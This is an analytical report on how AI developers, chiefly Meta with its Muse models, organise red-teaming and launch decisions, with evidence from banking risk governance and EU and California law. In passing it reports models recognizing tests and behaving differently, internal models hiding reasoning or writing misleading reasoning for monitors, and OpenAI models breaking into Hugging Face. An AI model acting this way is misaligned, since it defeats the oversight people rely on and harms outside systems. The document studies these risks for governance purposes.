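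Wang was the chief AI officer in April 2026, according to Urwin, and had been leading the group that built Meta's main models. Meta's framework gives the launch decision directly to the head of the division that wants to release the model. Zuckerberg can presumably overrule Wang, and the board oversees compliance, but neither has a set role in approving a launch. At OpenAI, safety and research also share an executive, but the chief executive or a designate decides whether to launch.

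Meta is developing a way for staff to report breaches confidentially or anonymously, with protection from retaliation. All reports will eventually go to the internal governance function, the chief AI officer and the director, which makes the route awkward for a red-teamer who thinks those two officers have broken the rules. Anthropic's equivalent route bypasses the officer in charge of its policy.

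Meta keeps testing partly separate from model training by withholding some of its tests for dangerous abilities, refusals and misbehaviour from the training teams, so that nobody can tune a model to pass them.

Meta also has an unusually specific rule for cybersecurity. Staff first give a model simple hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. If it solves fewer than 75% in every category, they rate it moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, they provisionally rate it high, and Meta may not deploy it until they have run harder tests, such as breaking into a defended company network without setting off an alarm. The puzzle score alone is therefore enough to delay a release. Meta gives no comparable threshold for biology, where its experts judge whether a model's performance would remove an obstacle for an attacker.

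### Muse Spark, from rating to release

Meta launched Muse Spark in its Meta AI assistant on April 8, 2026. It had already tried early versions on a small share of users, after preliminary tests and with safeguards against chemical and biological misuse switched on. Meta carried out the final assessment before the wider launch.

Without safeguards, the model did substantially better than human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Staff could not rule out that it would help someone carry out an attack, so they rated its chemical and biological risk as high. Meta then added refusals, ways to deter persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of users' behaviour. With these in place, it rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower and released the model.

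Meta's published evidence for this conclusion mostly concerns refusals of single prompts. The deployed assistant refused 98% of the requests in one set of dangerous biology questions and 99.4% in a set on chemical weapons. These rates are better than those of the competing models Meta tested, but they would not settle the virologist's case, because each of her prompts looks innocent. The long-term monitoring might catch her, but Meta withholds the details so that attackers cannot use them. That precaution is reasonable, but outsiders have to trust the company on the safeguard that matters most here.

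If she worked at Meta, her result of 4 successes in 50 would go into the assessment of remaining risk. The result would block the launch only if the officers concluded that it kept the risk above moderate. The framework calls for safeguards that withstand realistic, competent attackers but sets no pass mark.

Other results were less flattering, and none of them stopped the release:

- An outside red team found a handful of working jailbreaks. Meta fixed most of them in the assistant before launch, which means that it launched with some unfixed.
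- Automated attackers that could adapt over several turns of conversation got past the model's content rules 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.
- The outside testers at Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognized tests more often than any model it had examined. Meta looked into this and found an effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities or the launch decision.

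Meta had better reasons to launch despite some of these findings than others. Many of the attacks on agents in the report, for example, depended on tools that the assistant did not yet have. The unfixed jailbreaks are harder to judge, because Meta does not explain how serious they were or who accepted them. They fit the second of the four degrees of authority, since someone considered them and the launch went ahead.

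They may have had more effect on the next model. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) shows large improvements on the same kinds of attack. The success rate fell from 25.2% to 0.5% on its main jailbreak test, and from 11.9% to 0.7% on a test of hidden instructions in material an agent reads. Meta had been training its models against automated red-teaming, so the testers probably contributed to the improvement. Meta described the same cycle for Llama 2, in which a finding improves the next version more reliably than it delays the current one.

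### Ratings for the later models

Muse Spark 1.1 was the first model in the family that outside developers could build on, which gave attackers more ways to use it. It solved 92.9% of a public set of hacking puzzles on the first attempt, up from 65.4% for the original, but it rarely completed realistic attacks, succeeding 0.5% of the time on one set of multi-step scenarios. Meta still concluded that it could not rule out a high rating for cybersecurity, in addition to the existing one for chemical and biological risk.

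That was cautious, probably because of the rule that a model good at simple puzzles is rated high until harder tests show otherwise. *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the outside firm Irregular, had likewise found that the original model could carry out individual steps of an attack but not a complete one. A high rating is also easier to accept when it doesn't prevent a launch, and Meta released the model after adding safeguards and lowering the rating.

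The same two author teams wrote the July report, but its governance section no longer identifies the officers who made the decision or the departments they consulted, and instead refers readers to the framework's general process. *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta's follow-up on a version of the original model that reasons for longer, found that this version stayed within the same risk thresholds.

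In October 2026 Meta released its most capable models yet, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta again could not rule out a high chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and again rated the remaining risk moderate or lower. Meta published a model card and promised a fuller safety report "soon". Developers and subscribers to its coding tool could use the models from the first day (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026).

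The framework allows this, since it requires a report only "in a timely manner". Muse Spark's report is also dated 20 days after the launch, although Meta described its contents on launch day. Meta says it finished its assessment before the release in each of these cases, but outsiders could not check the full evidence until people were already using the model, much as happened with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

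There is no public example of Meta canceling a Muse model because of a high rating, or delaying one because of a red-team finding. Such cases may still exist, since a company has little reason to announce that an embarrassing problem delayed a launch.

### Weights that Meta could not take back

When Meta published the weights of a Llama model, anyone could copy them and run the model on their own computers. Meta could not see what users asked the model or cut off anyone who misused it. It could release a safer version later, but it could not make people delete the old one. Users could also retrain the model to remove its refusals, which takes far less computing power than building a model from scratch.

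Meta therefore had to act on red-team findings before an open release for the fixes to reach every user. If a tester found a way around the model's safeguards a week after release, a new filter would protect only people who chose to install it. Meta's decision not to publish the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 makes sense, because testing missed before release could not be made up later.

The 2026 framework also requires harder tests when Meta is considering publishing a model's weights. Staff must train the model further in dangerous subjects to estimate the most it could do, and must assume that attackers can retrain it too. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which applies the 2025 framework to an open model for writing software, left out tests of malicious retraining on the assumption that a typical attacker would not be an expert in language models. Meta's testers acknowledged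 the gap and said they intended to explore such tests in future.

Their main argument for release was that the model added little to what people could already download. It solved 10 of 40 professional hacking puzzles, about as many as three other open models, and like them failed to take over any of 10 practice machines. This comparison is sensible for a fairly weak model but flawed as a general rule, because each open release raises the baseline a company uses to judge the next one.

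Muse Spark broke with the Llama approach. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that the model was proprietary, though Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open-source models. The family now includes Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that people can run on their own machines. Its base version has a permissive open-source licence, according to NVIDIA. A repost of its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, includes ratings for the same three kinds of catastrophic risk as the framework. Meta therefore still releases some models openly but keeps its strongest ones closed.

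Meta can watch for misuse of a closed model, ban users and change the filters after launch, so a red team's work stays useful for as long as the model is in service. The public bounty on the Muse agent would make much less sense if Meta could not fix what people found. But being able to make changes after launch also weakens a tester's case for delaying it. An executive who faced the 4 successes in 50 with an open model had to accept them permanently, but can launch a closed model on time and promise a better filter soon after.

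Closing the models also left outside researchers with less evidence. They could examine a Llama model's weights and repeat Meta's tests without asking permission, but for Muse Wonder they depend on the access Meta sells or grants and on what the division that built the model publishes.

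## Does independence from the builders make findings count for more?

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI moved its safety teams into the division that builds its models, while Google decided to move its weapons testers out of the division that builds Gemini. Each company said its change would help safety. Banks have similarly argued since at least the late 1990s about whether the people who check risks should be independent of the people who take them. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 produced some data on that question.

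### The case for separation

When a manager's bonus depends on a release date, an unwelcome finding hurts them immediately by delaying the release for weeks. The harm the finding might prevent is uncertain, would come later, and would mostly fall on people outside the company. Even an honest manager in this position will tend to demand stronger evidence that a problem exists than that it doesn't.

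Such a manager can usually delay or limit an unwelcome finding without suppressing it, by asking for another round of tests, narrowing the question, or giving next month's computing time to a different project. In the invented case, the virologist's manager could truthfully describe her result as a gap in a filter and leave out that the model may know too much. The virologist will also learn what her manager likes to hear, and she may not spend a week looking for a result that she expects no one to act on.

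A senior committee or board is only a partial remedy, because it is unlikely to ask about a result that someone softened lower in the organization. A head of testing outside the research division, with a separate budget and direct access to the chief executive or the board, can report the result unedited. That person's career also depends more on finding problems than on shipping models, so outsiders have better reason to believe a report that finds none.

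### The case for integration

Testers have to find a problem before anyone can suppress it, and working beside the developers helps them find it. They get early access to a model, know which training changes might have given it new abilities, and can ask the right engineer about an odd result. A separate team often has to make do with the version the developers provide, and may not know what else to ask for. Google's weapons testers expected these difficulties when they learned they were leaving DeepMind.

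Early findings are also easier to act on, because nobody has yet promised customers a launch date. Engineers will probably fix problems faster for a colleague who understands the system and can retest it the same day. They can more easily dismiss an outsider's report if it contains a technical mistake.

Once a company has an independent checker, its developers may stop thinking of safety as their own job and start treating the checker as an obstacle. They may answer its questions accurately but volunteer no other information.

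Separating testers from developers mainly protects findings that testers have already made, while integrating the two groups mainly helps testers find more. Nobody outside the companies can count the findings that managers suppressed or testers missed, so it is hard to know which loss is larger. A company can get some of both benefits by having testers work among the developers but answer to somebody else. Testers' access depends largely on whom they work beside, while the pressure on them depends more on who sets their pay and reads their reports.

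### Three lines of defense

Risk managers in other industries divide this work using a standard model called the three lines of defense. The first line is the people who run the business, such as a bank's traders and lenders. Their work creates risks, which they must also manage. The second line, usually the risk and compliance departments, advises them, monitors them and challenges their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board.

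Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applied this model to AI developers. Research leads and product managers would form the first line, under the executives responsible for research or products. The second line would include the lawyers and a risk management team under a chief risk officer. Internal auditors who understand AI would form the third. Directors work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they are supposed to oversee, so the auditors would give them an independent source inside the company.

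Red-teaming can belong to any of the three lines. Developers do first-line work when they attack their own model before release, as Microsoft's developers did with its image generators. Microsoft's AI Red Team looks more like the second line, because it is independent of the product groups but still part of management. Schuett suggests that the third line could also bring in a red team to check whether the other two missed a risk. There is no public evidence that any of the five companies has its main red team in the third line.

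Schuett also thinks companies should generally avoid giving second-line duties to their safety, ethics, policy or governance teams, because members of those teams rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. Yet OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have put many of their testers in departments of this kind. Schuett's scheme puts a chief scientific officer at the top of the first line, so when Anthropic made its chief science officer the Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, it gave one person both a first-line job and something close to a second-line one.

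The third line was the least developed in the companies' published policies. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared safety frameworks and found that Anthropic and OpenAI provided for audits mainly as a check on security. Google mentioned auditing only as an example of a safeguard. Meta did not mention it, though the company has since described an internal review function. The comparison did not include Microsoft, whose framework is subject to internal audit.

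In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal audit professionals, which Schuett cites, 75% of those familiar with the model said their organization followed it. But Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better, though some of it is thin. In one survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, for example, managers of audited units saw a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units.

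Critics of the model make arguments similar to both of those about red teams. They say second-line staff are too close to the people who make the profits and adopt their appetite for risk. They also say these staff often lack the expertise to challenge the first line, and may not realize that they see only what it chooses to show them. Several lines can also create false confidence if each assumes that another has dealt with the problem. Schuett replies that these are reasons to improve the model rather than abandon it, and that its success probably depends mostly on how a company sets it up. That is plausible, but it makes the model hard to test, because supporters can blame any failure on a poor setup.

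### Risk officers in the financial crisis

There is better evidence on whether banks with powerful risk officers did better in the crisis. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large American bank holding companies, which owned 78% of the assets in the US banking system at the end of 2007. They gave each bank a yearly score for the strength of its risk management, using six facts:

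- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than average

They compared these scores with each bank's "tail risk", the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with stronger risk management before the crisis had lower tail risk during it. A score one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between an average bank and one clearly above average, was associated with 10.64% lower tail risk. Banks with higher scores also had fewer bad loans and better profits.

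Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the same increase was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk, or 13.2% lower when the analysis tracked changes within each bank. These differences are modest, since the average bank's shares fell 4.7% on its worst days and reductions of these sizes would bring that to about 4.45% and 4.1%.

The score mostly measures the risk officer's rank and pay and the board's attention, and does not record whom the officer reports to. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examines reporting lines directly. It covers 372 American banks but has reporting lines for only 85, mostly larger ones. The chief risk officer reported to the board in seven of these and to the chief executive in six.

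The average bank in this smaller group lost about 26% of its share value between July 2007 and December 2008. After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, Aebi and colleagues found that returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks whose risk officer reported to the board, and about 28 points lower at banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. Both comparisons are with banks that had neither arrangement. These differences are large, but they depend on 13 banks, so a few unusual cases could account for much of them.

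Formal status did not help on its own. Returns were no better at banks whose risk officer sat on the executive board, and all six officers who reported to the chief executive had such a seat. Having a risk committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, while each meeting it held in a year was associated with returns about 5 points higher. Taken literally, these figures mean a committee had to meet six or seven times a year to offset the lower returns, and the average was about four. A committee that rarely meets may exist mainly to satisfy regulators.

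Neither study proves that strong risk officers prevented losses. Caution may lead a bank both to take fewer risks and to give its risk officer more power. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. The banks with the highest tail risk in 1998, the year of the Russian financial crisis, did not strengthen their risk management more than others afterwards, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change. Further statistical tests suggested that shifts in a bank's appetite for risk could not explain the whole result. Aebi and colleagues had no good method for separating cause from correlation.

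### How far the comparison goes

Banking and AI development have similar incentives. Before 2007, a trader could earn a large bonus from a position that would probably make money that year but might ruin the bank in a later year. An AI executive can gain customers by launching now, while the worst consequences remain unlikely and distant. In both industries, the risks are complicated enough that outsiders struggle to judge them.

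However, both banking studies measured harm mainly through the banks' own shares and profits. The worst harm from an AI model would largely fall on people who own no stock in the company that made it. A board that represents stockholders may therefore respond less strongly to a warning about a biological weapon than to one about bad mortgages. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is one attempt to deal with this problem.

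A bank's risk officer can start from a record of what the bank owns and owes, but a red team has to discover what a model can do, which even its developers may not know. Access and technical skill therefore matter more in AI than in banking, which strengthens the case for integration. Schuett adds that AI companies focus unusually heavily on research, and that a general-purpose technology poses broader risks than most products.

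The biggest difference may be that a chief risk officer does a different job from a red-teamer. The nearest equivalents to a chief risk officer are the people who weigh a red team's findings, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer or OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The studies therefore give some support for letting a senior person who is not responsible for launches take findings straight to the board, but almost none for moving the testers away from the developers.

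Independence may also cost money when nothing goes wrong. Aebi and colleagues warn that stronger risk governance could lower a bank's performance in normal times. An AI company that delays a model could lose customers to a competitor, and if the competitor's similar model causes no disaster, the delay will look like a mistake. A risk officer may lose favor for good advice well before anyone can tell that it was good.

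### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act places obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, developers may show compliance by other means, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcement on August 2, 2026.

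The part of the code on severe risks closely resembles the three lines of defense. Companies that sign it must define and assign responsibility for managing these risks, for monitoring how well the company manages them, and for assuring the board that the process works. A board committee or another independent body oversees this work, and at least one member of senior management is in charge of the monitoring. Because the code separates responsibility for managing a risk from responsibility for monitoring it, a company that gave both to its head of research would need to justify doing so.

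The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also requires companies to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. This could help a red team as much as a rule on independence would. Testers who can't get computing time or find out how the developers trained a model can be ineffective even if nobody overrules them. A company that moves its testers away from the builders would have to make sure they still got that information.

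The EU's Code of Practice sets stricter rules on independence for outsiders than for employees. Companies must have both their own staff and qualified outside evaluators test a model, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out. To count as independent, an outsider must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. Under the code, companies should also promote a "healthy risk culture", for example by giving staff who assess risks "sufficient independence" to reach unbiased conclusions. Other examples include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who report severe risks to the authorities.

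The code does not assign red-teaming to a department. A company could probably satisfy it with testers in research, security or policy if it could show who monitored the risk and how the testers could challenge a decision.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) is similarly general. It requires a company's safety framework to cover internal governance but lets the company choose which department owns red-teaming. It also bans materially false statements, so a company that called its red team independent when it wasn't could be taking a legal risk.

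The Act also protects whistleblowers. This matters to red-teamers because, when a manager ignores a serious finding, the tester who made it may be one of the few people who know about it. Legal protection makes it safer to report the finding elsewhere, but it doesn't oblige the manager to act on it. The protection is most useful if executives take warnings more seriously because they know the warnings could reach the authorities.

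### Models that never reach a launch

Developers use their models internally before releasing them, to write code and do research, and a model can cause harm during that period. The arguments above, however, all rest on the assumption that a finding matters most when a company is deciding whether to release a model. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 included one that the company had not released. A review at launch could not have prevented the break-in, however independent the people in charge of it were.

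By late 2026 this had become a larger problem. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models were hard or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some models had reportedly hidden their reasoning or written misleading reasoning for the monitors. The sources disagreed about whether researchers could solve the problem, and some wanted the companies to stop training new models.

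Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson also said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In Mills's account, neither company denied that employees have these fears. The number of sources is good evidence that the worry is widespread, but the article does not show what share of the staff holds it or how strong the technical evidence is.

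Anthropic is right that a model used only inside the company can still be dangerous. Keeping it internal prevents some harm, because the public can't use it to plan an attack. The virologist's 4 successes in 50 would matter much less if only vetted employees could send prompts. But internal use may increase other dangers, since staff are likely to give the model access to valuable code, computing power and research. A red team would need to focus on whether the model sabotages its work, escapes its test environment or deceives the people monitoring it.

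The companies' own rules only partly cover this period. OpenAI's staff can pause internal activity when a serious alert goes off, and Google requires approval for some high-risk internal uses. Anthropic usually lets employees work with a new model before its alignment audit is complete. The EU code covers models that a company develops or uses, as well as those it sells, and calls for lighter tests throughout a model's life. It requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market and again in certain other circumstances. A company that never plans to sell a model therefore doesn't face the most predictable deadline for that assessment.

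Internal use also makes it harder to choose between separation and integration. Testers need to be close to the developers, because no customer or independent researcher will find the problems they miss. But the research division is now the model's main user as well as its builder. If the testers report to the head of research, restricting the model in response to a finding would slow down that executive's own staff. Testers would need a way to raise objections with someone who doesn't depend on the model, well before anyone had set a launch date.
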